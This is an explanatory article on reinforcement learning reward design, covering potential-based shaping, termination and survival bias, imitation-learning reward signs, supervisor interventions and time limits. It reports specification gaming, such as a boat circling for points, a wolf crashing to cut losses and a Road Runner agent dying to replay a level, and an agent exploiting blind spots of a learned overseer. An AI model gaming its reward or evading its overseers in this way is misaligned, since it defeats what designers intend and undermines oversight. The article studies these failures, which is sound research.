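Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that an agent stands still in a state with a potential of −10. At each step it receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10, or +0.1. If it stays forever, its discounted total is 10. If it instead moves at once to a state with a potential of 0 and stays there, it receives 10 immediately and nothing afterward, so its total is the same.

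The general result follows from adding up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps, with each one discounted. All the potentials in the middle cancel, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. The agent's actions can't change Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as N grows, provided that the potentials have some finite limit. In an episode that does end, it may not be zero.

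### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this leftover term can reverse an agent's choice. In his example, an agent chooses between two exits that both end the episode. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The state before the exits has a potential of 0. With shaping, the first exit is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent takes the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the first exit is worth 990 and the second 109.9.

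The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The exits are then worth 0 and 100, as they were without shaping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping gives the agent a state's potential when it arrives and takes it away on the next step. The last state has no next step, so the agent keeps any nonzero potential that state has.

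Grześ had earlier proposed a different fix, giving no shaping reward for the last move of an episode. He found that this doesn't work, because the leftover then comes from the potential of the state just before the end, which can be just as misleading.

A nonzero potential at the end can also affect when an agent finishes, even if there is only one way to finish. The leftover term, γᴺΦ(s_N), acts like a discounted final score, so a positive potential gives the agent an extra reason to hurry and a negative one gives it a reason to delay. Klassen's bicycle example gives the goal a potential of 9, which is harmless only because the example has no discounting and a single end.

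Setting the final potential to zero also solves the problem of constant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a potential of −10 in every state adds a reward of +0.1 on every step, like a bonus for surviving. If the end of the episode has the same potential, the agent gains by delaying it. If the end has a potential of zero, the last step adds +10, which equals the discounted total of the +0.1 rewards the agent would collect by continuing forever. This is mathematically the same as the correction by De Asis, Elsayed and He.

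Grześ's rule applies to episodes that end at a time limit, as well as to those that end in a goal or a crash. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in any episode that continues past it. The rule assumes that the learning algorithm gives the final state a value of zero. If the algorithm instead treats the cut-off as a truncation and adds its own estimate of the final state's value, the designer should keep that state's ordinary potential, because an estimate learned from shaped rewards already accounts for the potential that later steps would subtract.

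Some researchers break the rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a form of shaping that keeps nonzero potentials in terminal states. This has a stronger effect on learning speed, but it no longer guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same.

### Whether shaping would have fixed the boat

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy under the designer's original reward, so it helps only if that reward is right. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. By OpenAI's own account, though, the game's score came from the targets, and there was no separate reward for finishing. Adding potential-based rewards to that score would have left circling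 just as good as before. A designer would first have to replace the score with a reward for finishing, and could then use progress along the course as a potential.

The gridworld has a similar difficulty. Leike and colleagues point out that its reward is not potential-based, which is one way to understand the loophole. A potential that depended only on the boat's position would remove the gain from moving back and forth, but without discounting, a complete lap would also earn nothing extra, because it returns the boat to where it started. The designer would still have to reward laps directly.

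Loops with other causes need other fixes. An agent may also circle because a reward learned from demonstrations is positive everywhere, or stand still because it gets a survival bonus at every step. In the Q*bert games, as in CoastRunners, the points came from the game itself, though in one Q*bert game they came from a bug that nobody had anticipated.

OpenAI suggested ways to avoid writing the reward by hand. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or people could judge whole episodes. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. They also suggested that an agent could infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that it might infer the wrong one. If most racing games give only a small penalty for driving off the road, the agent might treat driving off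 the road as minor even where much more is at stake.

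## Ending early to stop losing reward: Road Runner, the wolf and the sheep

The boat in the lagoon scored more by never finishing because each extra circle added points. If each extra step loses points instead, an agent can score highest by ending the episode as soon as possible, even by crashing. Researchers call this incentive termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a three-state environment that can expose it.

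### When quitting pays

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) recounts an example from a coworker who was training an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended without a penalty if the agent went out of bounds, and the agent learned to walk out. Irpan explains that negative reward was plentiful in the room and positive reward was too hard to reach, so a quick end with a reward of 0 was better than a long episode.

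Let q be the penalty for quitting, C the total cost that the agent can expect if it continues, and V the prize it can expect, meaning the size of the prize times the chance of winning it. Quitting returns −q and continuing returns V − C, so quitting is better when

q < C − V

With discounting, each quantity is a discounted sum. In Irpan's story q is zero, so leaving is better whenever the expected penalties exceed the expected prize. The agent that took a penalty of 5 to escape an endless penalty of 0.1 per step met the same condition, since C was 10 and V was 0. The ideal agents of Martin and colleagues also meet it when all rewards are negative, and they choose certain death because it carries no penalty.

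C and V both depend on what the agent would do if it continued. A skilled navigator loses little reward on the way to its target and nearly always arrives, while a beginner in the same room may keep losing reward and never get there. Whether quitting is the best choice can therefore depend on the agent's policy, even when the rewards are the same.

Irpan warns that he heard this story secondhand in conversation, as he did others, and had seen no video of the behavior, though it did not seem implausible to him. The condition above shows that such a result is possible. But the story includes no reward values, so nobody can tell whether leaving was the best policy available or only the best one the agent had found.

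### The wolf that ran into a rock

A similar case spread widely on the Chinese internet in 2021. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, summarizes an article about it from the Chinese outlet AI Era. The designers of a small game trained wolves to hunt sheep. A wolf received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for every second, a penalty meant to make it hurry.

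After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. A wolf would run into a rock and die because this lost fewer points than a long, failed chase. Many people on the social network Weibo saw their own burnout in the wolf, and one compared the lost seconds to the youth of temporary workers.

Suppose that a chase lasts T seconds and succeeds with probability p, and that the episode then ends. Without discounting, the chase has an expected return of 10p − 0.1T. A crash at the start returns −1, so it is better when

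p < (T − 10)/100

If a chase would last 20 seconds, crashing gives the wolf a higher expected reward when its chance of catching the sheep is below 10%. For a 60-second chase, the threshold is 50%. Beyond 110 seconds, crashing is better even if the wolf is certain to catch the sheep. If the chase would take less than 10 seconds, chasing is better however low the chance of success.

A wolf that can crash at any time can instead hunt for one more second and then decide again. It loses 0.1 points in that second, and a catch is worth 11 points more than a crash. Hunting for another second is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a catch in that second is above 1 in 110, or about 0.9%. Equivalently, hunting until it succeeds is better than crashing at once if this takes less than 110 seconds on average.

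This is a low bar, so crashing was probably never the best policy under these rewards. That fits a video in which one of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said that the main problem was too little training and that the wolves improved once the designers increased the number of iterations. Eventually the wolf learned to catch the sheep. ChinAI mentions no change to the rewards. If they did stay the same, the wolf had learned a poor policy that further training could improve, rather than exploiting a loophole that made crashing optimal.

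The evidence is an English summary of a Chinese article about the designers' own account. It doesn't give the episode length, the number of training runs or the wolves' scores. It is enough to establish the reward values and the general course of events, but not how often training on these rewards would produce a crashing wolf. Stories like this one spread because the result is funny, so the number of them is weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

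The obvious fixes have side effects. If the penalty for hitting a rock were 10 instead of 1, a wolf with no chance of a catch would do better to stay alive for up to 100 seconds. But it would have no reason to chase anything, since standing still costs the same 0.1 per second as chasing. Removing the time penalty would remove the advantage of crashing, but without discounting, a slow catch would be worth as much as a quick one.

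### Why quitting looks best early in training

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from what the agent has done. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random, so the algorithm learns the value of continuing when the agent acts badly.

As an invented example, suppose an untrained wolf catches a sheep in 5% of its episodes, which last 60 seconds each. Its average return is 0.5 − 6 = −5.5. A wolf that hits a rock after two seconds gets −1.2, and a skilled wolf that always catches its sheep after 20 seconds gets 8. The skilled policy earns the highest return, but it requires many correct moves in a row. A randomly moving wolf hits rocks by accident, so crashing is the first large improvement the algorithm is likely to find.

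Once the wolf crashes within two seconds, its episodes contain almost no chases, so the algorithm has little data from which to learn hunting. Small changes to the policy don't help much either, because a wolf that hesitates for a second before crashing usually just loses another 0.1. Crashing quickly is a local optimum, meaning that it beats every similar policy, though a very different policy would do far better.

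The trap need not be permanent. When a sheep is very near, even a clumsy wolf may have a better than 1 in 110 chance of catching it in the next second, so training would favor a short chase. The wolf could then apply what it learned to longer chases. This may be how additional training got the wolf out of the trap, though the designers do not explain how it worked.

Irpan considers poor local optima much more common than clever ways of exploiting a reward. His example is a simulated two-legged robot that was rewarded for its forward speed and learned to move along on its back. He guesses that the robot first discovered through random movement that falling forward was better than standing still, and that training then made falling a habit. In his account, it next found that a backflip earned a bit more, and from there learning to slide was easier than learning to get up and run. Unlike this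 robot, some agents can end the episode, which gives them an extra local optimum that is often very easy to find.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) provides more direct evidence of this by mapping how the total cost of balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that tends to fall over, varies with the way it moves. When the researchers ended an episode as soon as the pendulum left an allowed region, a new local optimum appeared, in which the pendulum moves to the boundary, ending the episode and avoiding further costs. The optimum disappeared when they added an "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step, or expressed the task in rewards instead of costs.

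Ending episodes early was otherwise useful because it kept the pendulum from settling into another local optimum, hanging straight down. The researchers conclude that early termination can do harm when the positive and negative parts of a reward are badly balanced. Too large an alive bonus instead encourages the agent to prolong the episode, which is called survival bias.

### Road Runner: dying to replay a level

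An agent playing Road Runner, an Atari game based on the Warner Bros. cartoon, also kills itself, and secondary accounts disagree about why. According to some, it dies at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. According to others, it dies so that it can replay level 1 and score more points.

The player controls the Road Runner, a bird that flees along a road from Wile E. Coyote. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) lists the main sources of points as picking up birdseed, worth 100, and getting the Coyote run over by a car, worth 1,000. The player loses lives mainly by touching the Coyote.

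The original description of the deaths supports the replay account. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) write that dying at a precise time makes the agent repeat part of level 1, where it earns more points than it would in level 2, because level 2 takes a long time to master. They call this the "Score Exploit" and describe it as a local optimum that would never trap a human player.

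The other account probably persists because the agent's weakness in level 2 is part of the explanation. In an invented example, an agent could pick up five birdseeds in level 2 before the Coyote caught it, for 500 points, or 30 by repeating the end of level 1, for 3,000. It would lose one life either way, so dying early would earn it 2,500 more points, and all of the gain would come from level 1. Saunders and colleagues mention no loss of points in level 2 that the agent could avoid by dying early.

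Other researchers had noticed an exploit in this game without describing the deaths. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, define a score exploit as a way of maximizing the score without achieving the game's stated objective, and list Road Runner among eight Atari games where simple exploration finds one. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that agents on Road Runner typically reach superhuman scores with an exploit very unlike human play. The evidence for the deaths therefore comes from Saunders and colleagues, who trained agents on the game and watched videos of them.

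The Road Runner agent, like the Q*bert agent that jumped to its death beside an enemy, gives up a life and keeps playing. Its return includes the points it earns after the death, so the quitting condition, which assumes that nothing follows the end, does not apply.

Whether this is true during training depends on when the researchers end an episode. An Atari game ends when the player has no lives left, but many researchers have ended training episodes at each lost life. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) calls this practice essential to matching the results of DQN, an influential early Atari agent, and says it is difficult to imagine an optimal policy that would lose a life. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) points out that the practice makes agents averse to risk, since an ended episode is worth 0. A Road Runner agent trained this way would earn no reward for replaying part of level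 1 after dying, and it would forfeit any points from level 2. Saunders and colleagues ended episodes at each lost life for their Space Invaders agent but list no such setting for Road Runner.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. They concede that agents then often have difficulty learning the consequences of losing a life, but they want algorithms to rely on as little game-specific information as possible. Ending the episode at each lost life can also hurt performance. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, one of Bellemare and colleagues' agents averaged about 1,127 points after 200 million frames when a lost life did not end the episode, and about 143 when it did. They point out that in most games, losing a life is very different from starting again.

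### Blocking the deaths

Saunders and colleagues used Road Runner to test whether an overseer could keep a learning agent from ever making a serious mistake. They counted any death on level 1 as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to die, the person replaced its action with a safe one and its reward with a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network called the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the rest of training.

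At first the agent rarely died, but after 16 million frames it died almost as often as an agent with no overseer. The Blocker still prevented the usual exploit, but the agent had found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed to recognize the danger because that position looks unlike the rest of the game.

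They then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and retrained it. The agent died about once every 200 frames without an overseer, once every 500 with the early Blocker, and once every 10,000 with the corrected one. The corrected Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 50 compared with no overseer, but the researchers had hoped for no deaths.

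Saunders and colleagues write that the agent learns to kill itself "intentionally", and they call it an adversary of the Blocker. But their explanation doesn't require the agent to intend anything or to know that the Blocker exists. They describe its exploration as a random search for situations where the Blocker makes errors, and any death that happened to increase its reward would become more frequent through training.

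The researchers also trained an agent that was penalized for dying but that nobody blocked after the initial period of human oversight. They set the penalty 15,000 points above the best score that an agent had achieved, so that dying would always lose more reward than it gained. The agent kept dying anyway, and at unpredictable times it got stuck with a policy that led to a quick death and a large loss.

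They studied the cause in a version of Pong where the agent was forbidden to move the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. An agent still in training attempted this in about 12 of every 1,000 episodes. The figure fell to 3 when the researchers froze its network, and to 0 when they also removed the randomness from its choices. They attribute the relapses mainly to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as training continues. As the agent gets better at avoiding the penalty, it has fewer experiences of the penalty to learn from.

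A video of an agent that dies quickly therefore can't show whether dying increased its reward. To find out, we have to compare the reward it got with what it would have got by continuing. Saunders and colleagues did this roughly for the agent with the early Blocker. Its deaths rose in several bursts before it discovered the corner of the screen, but its reward fell each time, so they counted those bursts as failures of the Blocker rather than as a Score Exploit.

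## Imitation learning: controlled tests of the sign of the reward

The wolf and the Road Runner agent are single cases, each with one set of rewards. A better test of survival bias and termination bias would change the sign of the reward and keep the task the same. Researchers have run several tests close to this in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations instead of a reward that a designer wrote. Many imitation learning methods build a reward whose sign depends on the formula the programmer picks.

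### How a classifier becomes a reward

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioral cloning, which records the action the expert took in each state and fits a policy to predict those actions. It often fails because small errors add up and carry the agent into states that the demonstrations don't cover.

Adversarial imitation learning also lets the agent practice in the environment. It trains two networks in turn, a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a single step, consisting of a state and an action, came from the expert and not from the agent. The policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward that rises with D. If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator can't tell their steps apart and outputs 0.5 for every step. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016.

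Programmers commonly use one of two formulas for the reward, −log(1 − D) or log D. Because D lies between 0 and 1, the first is always positive and the second always negative. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), adds the two together and can have either sign. With natural logarithms, they give these rewards:

| Probability D that the step is the expert's | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
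|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

Every formula gives more reward to steps that look more like the expert's, but the agent gets zero reward once an episode has ended. Because the first formula gives only positive rewards, even the least expert-like step is worth more than having finished, while the second gives only negative rewards, making even the most expert-like step worth less.

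### A detour that pays

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequence in a three-state environment. The agent starts in state 1 and can move to state 2. From there it can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes straight from 1 to 2 to the goal. The agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal.

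The best possible discriminator compares how often each step occurs in the two sets of data. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D for that step is 0. With the always-positive formula, the rewards are about 0.3, 0.477 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues use base-10 logarithms here. Natural logarithms would multiply every reward by 2.3 and leave the ranking unchanged.)

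With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes return

direct: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

detour: 0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The detour earns more because the agent collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice and loses only a little from the extra discounting of the final step. Kostrikov and colleagues calculate that the expert's direct route is better only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for reaching the goal. That threshold is about 2% at γ = 0.99, but here the reward for moving from 1 to 2 is 63% of the goal reward. The discount factor would have to fall below about 0.73 for the direct route to earn more.

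An agent that already copies the expert perfectly would also gain from the detour. The discriminator then gives 0.5 for both of the expert's steps, so each earns 0.3, and the direct route returns about 0.6. If the step back still earned nothing, the detour would return about 0.89. Training would therefore move the agent away from the expert's behavior.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, give a more general version. They imagine an ideal discriminator that pays R for every expert action and 0 for any other. Just before the last step, the agent can finish and collect R. It can also waste a step, collect R on the next one, and repeat this forever, which is worth

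R × γ/(1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever γ is above about 0.618, and about 50 times R when γ is 0.99. The bicycle that rode in circles could also keep collecting reward, because its reward was not potential-based and so nothing cancelled what it earned on each circle.

### What an untrained discriminator can teach

Kostrikov and colleagues then tested how much of GAIL's success came from the sign of its reward. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls or otherwise gets into a bad position. They replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from demonstrations.

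With a constant reward, the agent still scored about 1,000 on Hopper's own reward, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioral cloning achieved. The standard Hopper task gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays up and ends episodes after 1,000 steps, so an agent that just avoids falling scores about 1,000. A constant reward contains no information about how to hop, but the total reward grew with the length of the episode, which was enough to teach the agent to stay up.

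The same formula failed on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a robot arm at a table with three blocks. One task was to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and the other was to push one block next to another. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality, moving the gripper with a hand-held controller. With 600 demonstrations and the always-positive reward, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's policy.

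You can't tell from a failure rate alone whether an agent was stalling. Jena and colleagues also measured episode length, in five small grid tasks that should end with success. With the always-positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in all five. The agent succeeded in 3% of attempts at the easiest task and never succeeded at the others.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, uses the formula that can take either sign to learn a reward that should still work if the environment changes. At the start of training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so D is low and nearly every step has a negative reward. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. The wolf faced similar incentives, since a beginner loses reward by continuing, but in AIRL the reward for the same step can change from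 negative to positive if the agent survives long enough to improve.

### A reward for the ended state

Kostrikov and colleagues trace these problems to the value of zero that the algorithms assign to an ended episode. Their remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, also has the discriminator score the ended state. They add one number to the description of each state, which is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise, and set all the other numbers to zero once it has ended. When an episode reaches a true end, they add a step from the ended state to itself to the training data, for both the expert and the agent.

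The last step of an episode is then worth

r(last step) + γ × r(ended state)/(1 − γ)

where the second part is the discounted total of receiving the ended state's reward forever. De Asis, Elsayed and He later proposed a term of the same form, but they calculate it from a known constant, while here the discriminator learns it from the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues found that putting this total directly into the calculation was much less stable than letting the algorithm learn it step by step.

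In the three-state example, this reverses the ranking. When the agent copies the expert perfectly, the discriminator gives 0.5 for the ended state too, so the reward there is also 0.3 per step. The direct route now collects 0.3 at every step forever, which is worth about 30. The detour collects the same rewards except on the step back, where the reward is zero, so it is worth about 0.3 less.

The method can also favor staying alive. If the expert rarely falls and the agent often does, ended episodes make up a larger share of the agent's data than of the expert's. The discriminator then learns that ended episodes are unlike the expert's, and falling becomes worth less than continuing to hop. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from human demonstrations that had not helped it before.

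### Tasks with several endings

Jena and colleagues objected that an episode can end in more than one way. In three of their five grid tasks, the agent could end the episode without success. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door always ends the episode. In DistShift the agent must reach a goal without touching lava, and touching lava also ends the episode. Episodes in the other two tasks, Empty and DoorKey, end only at the goal.

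The extra number added by Kostrikov and colleagues shows that an episode has ended, but not how. The discriminator can give a low score to the step where the agent opens the wrong door, because the expert never does that. But that score counts once, while the reward for the ended state counts about 99 times at γ = 0.99. If most of the reward comes from the ended state, the agent earns nearly as much for opening the wrong door as for opening the right one.

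The team trained each agent on 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each, with three random seeds, and tested it in 20 episodes per seed. It called the formula log D − log(1 − D) "neutral" because its value can be positive or negative. The success rates were:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
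| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always negative, untrained discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the ended state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the learned reward for the ended state, the agent opened the correct door in GoToDoor about one time in four, the same rate as picking a door at random, as the objection predicts. But Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which learns only from the agent's latest episodes, while the original also reuses old ones. They found their version slow to learn, perhaps because it has an extra reward to estimate, so part of the gap may come from the change of algorithm.

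The row for the untrained discriminator shows the reverse of the Hopper experiment. A constant penalty per step, with no demonstrations, solved Empty every time because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. It never solved RedBlueDoors, where the agent could end the episode by opening the blue door. For GoToDoor, the paper's text gives 25% rather than the table's 38%, and explains that the agent goes to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time.

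The advantage of the neutral reward over the always-negative one is much less certain. In GoToDoor it amounts to about two more successes in 60 episodes, from only three training runs. However, the always-negative reward also produced shorter episodes there along with fewer successes, which is consistent with termination bias.

### Whether a neutral formula removes the bias

Jena and colleagues argue that the neutral reward removes both biases. If an ideal discriminator gives R for an expert step and −R for any other, an agent that loops instead of finishing receives −R and R in turn. Its return from that point on is −R/(1 + γ), which is always less than the R it would get for finishing. An agent that ends the episode with a wrong step also gets −R instead of R.

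This proof assumes a discriminator that can already identify the expert's action in every state. AIRL uses the same neutral formula, and the early endings that Kostrikov and colleagues observed came from a discriminator that gave low scores to nearly everything the agent did early in training. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) tested the neutral formula on tasks where this matters, training GAIL agents with eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with five demonstrations and five random seeds for each.

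On a scale where 0 is failure and 1 is roughly the expert's level, the neutral reward scored about 0 on Hopper and on two other walking robots, Ant and Walker2d. The always-negative reward did no better on these three, while the always-positive reward scored between 1.0 and 1.1. On HalfCheetah, whose episodes all have the same length, the three rewards scored within 0.01 of one another, as we should expect if the sign matters only because it affects episode length.

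Wang's results are consistent with those of Kostrikov and colleagues, although Wang presents the success of the always-positive reward as a conflict. Kostrikov and colleagues had already reported that this reward works well where an agent should stay alive, and the walking-robot tasks are of that kind. The grid tasks reward finishing quickly, so a formula that starts negative does little harm there, but it teaches a walking robot to fall.

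A positive reward isn't enough either. One of Wang's reward formulas, e raised to the power D, is always at least 1, but it scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about 0 on Ant. Wang suspects that it gives too much reward early in training for steps that look nothing like the expert's.

Some engineers still choose the sign to suit the task. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) trains walking robots with an imitation reward between 0 and 1, plus a separate reward for following speed commands. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses negative rewards for robots that handle objects, where success ends the episode. Positive rewards encourage these robots to "stay alive" and never complete the task, so the method makes every reward negative by subtracting the largest possible reward at each step. Jena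 and colleagues' results suggest that this is safe only if success is the easiest way to end the episode.

### A matched pair of tasks

These comparisons either change the formula and the task together or use tasks that differ in many ways. *DERAIL* isolates the sign more cleanly with two tasks adapted from the three-state example, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, which differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until a limit of ten steps, or leave for a third state, which ends the episode. The best policy is to stay in EarlyTerm+, where every reward is +1, and to leave at the first opportunity in EarlyTerm−, where every reward is −1.

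The researchers gave each algorithm demonstrations from an optimal expert, who stays in the first task and leaves in the second. An algorithm that learned from the demonstrations should succeed at both tasks, while a biased one should succeed only at the task that suits its bias.

Two of three published implementations of GAIL, run with 15 random seeds and 500,000 steps each, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third had the opposite results. All three are called GAIL, so a researcher who tested only one of them on one task could have concluded that GAIL works perfectly or that it doesn't work at all.

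*DERAIL* also tests a method that learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of short clips instead of from demonstrations. The method did as well as the expert in some runs and no better than random in others. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored whether a clip ended the episode. In these tasks, all clips of the same length have the same total reward, so the comparisons provided no information for learning the reward, and the reward network's random starting values determined whether the agent stayed or left.

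Environments this small can't show how much such a bias matters in practice, but the Hopper results suggest it can matter a great deal. The developers of imitation, a widely used library of these algorithms, warn that reward learning in some popular test tasks "can be solved by learning a single bit: the sign of the reward". Their paper on the library, *imitation* (2022), also advises against tasks with variable-length episodes, which it says confounded earlier evaluations.

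They don't consider the remedy of Kostrikov and colleagues sufficient for a fair test. It corrects the bias, but the rule that ends the episode still reveals information about the reward, which a corrected algorithm can also use. They recommend episodes of fixed length, where no policy can gain by prolonging or ending the episode. By default, the library raises an error if someone tries to train an affected algorithm on episodes of varying length.

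### Ending the episode without a penalty

In the tests so far, the reward that made ending an episode better or worse than continuing it came from a discriminator or from the task. A supervisor can create the same incentive just by stopping the agent. People who supervise robots often have an emergency stop, and an agent can learn from when they use it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied this kind of training in simulation, with a well-trained policy acting as the human supervisor. By default, this policy stopped the agent whenever the agent's action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin.

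The method starts with a policy that has learned the task imperfectly from demonstrations. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 for every other step. The training objective also rewards it for staying close to the starting policy, which contains what it learned from the demonstrations.

In one experiment, where the agent had to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, the researchers set the reward for interventions to zero as well. With no reward to learn from, the policy should have stayed the same. But the researchers recorded each intervention as a termination, and the policy learned to avoid interventions and its success rate collapsed.

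The cause is the difference between termination and truncation. The learning algorithm counts the future as worth zero after a termination, but after a truncation it still counts V(s′), its estimate of the value of the next state.

Suppose, for illustration, that V(s′) is 50 and γ is 0.99. An ordinary step is then worth 49.5, while a step that ends in termination is worth 0. An intervention that counts as a termination therefore reduces the agent's value by 49.5, although its official penalty is zero. If it counts as a truncation, it is worth 49.5 like any other step. If the researchers also restore the penalty, it is worth exactly 1 less.

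V(s′) isn't zero because the agent still earns the other terms of the objective at each step. Pronovost and colleagues explain that the agent loses all of these when an episode ends, and that this loss outweighs the pull toward the starting policy. The direction of the effect implies that the values were mostly positive. If they had been negative, the same rule would have given the agent a reason to provoke interventions.

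Pronovost and colleagues found another way that training without any intervention reward could ruin a policy. On HalfCheetah, performance collapsed because of how they had first represented the starting policy's choice of actions. They corrected this in all of their experiments, so it is unlikely to explain the result on Lunar Lander, where the intervention rate also fell. They also had a theoretical reason to avoid terminations, since an emergency stop is not part of the task and their proofs assume that the environment works the same way with or without a supervisor.

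With truncation, the full method landed successfully about 99% of the time. The experiments used no human supervisors. Truncation depends on a good estimate of V(s′), the value of a state from which the stopped episode provides no further experience.

Truncation removes the hidden penalty, but it can't make up for interventions that give too little information about the task. In another Lunar Lander experiment, the simulated supervisor intervened only when the craft came down too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, while one also rewarded for staying close to its starting policy learned to land.

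## Training under visible and hidden time limits

Like an emergency stop, a time limit ends an episode from outside. Time limits are far more common, because researchers usually train agents in episodes of limited length. The learning algorithm needs a rule for what the agent loses when time runs out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) works out which rule suits which task and shows what agents learn under the wrong one.

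### Two kinds of task

Some tasks end at a fixed time. A football team that is a goal behind, for example, has until the final whistle to score. Pardo and colleagues call such tasks time-limited. Walking is time-unlimited, because a walking robot should be able to keep going indefinitely, and researchers stop it only to give it fresh experience from a new start.

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the value of each state s. After every step, they move this estimate toward a target, normally the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next state, s′. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the algorithm uses one estimate to improve another. The two kinds of task need different targets when a time limit ends the episode.

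In a time-limited task, the target is

r, if the episode has ended for any reason, including the time limit

r + γV(s′, time left), otherwise

A time-aware agent receives the time left as part of its input, so the same position can have a high value early in the episode and a low one near the end.

In a time-unlimited task, the target is

r, if the task itself has ended, for instance because the robot fell

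r + γV(s′), otherwise, including when the time limit stopped the episode

The method Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping treats the time limit as a truncation, while the rule for time-limited tasks treats it as a termination.

Pardo and colleagues found that a common mistake is to treat the time limit as a termination without showing the agent how much time remains. Suppose an agent receives 1 on every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Its return is about 100 with 1,000 steps left, 63 with 100 left, 9.6 with ten left and 1 on the last step. If the state looks the same at all these times, the algorithm has to fit a single number to all of them. Pardo and colleagues saw this in a task where the agent balances a rod on a moving cart. The agent that could see the time remaining quickly learned a value that fell as time ran out, while the agent that couldn't slowly learned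 a constant.

### Jumping at the last moment

The simplest task in "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning", the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave state B, where every later step gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps.

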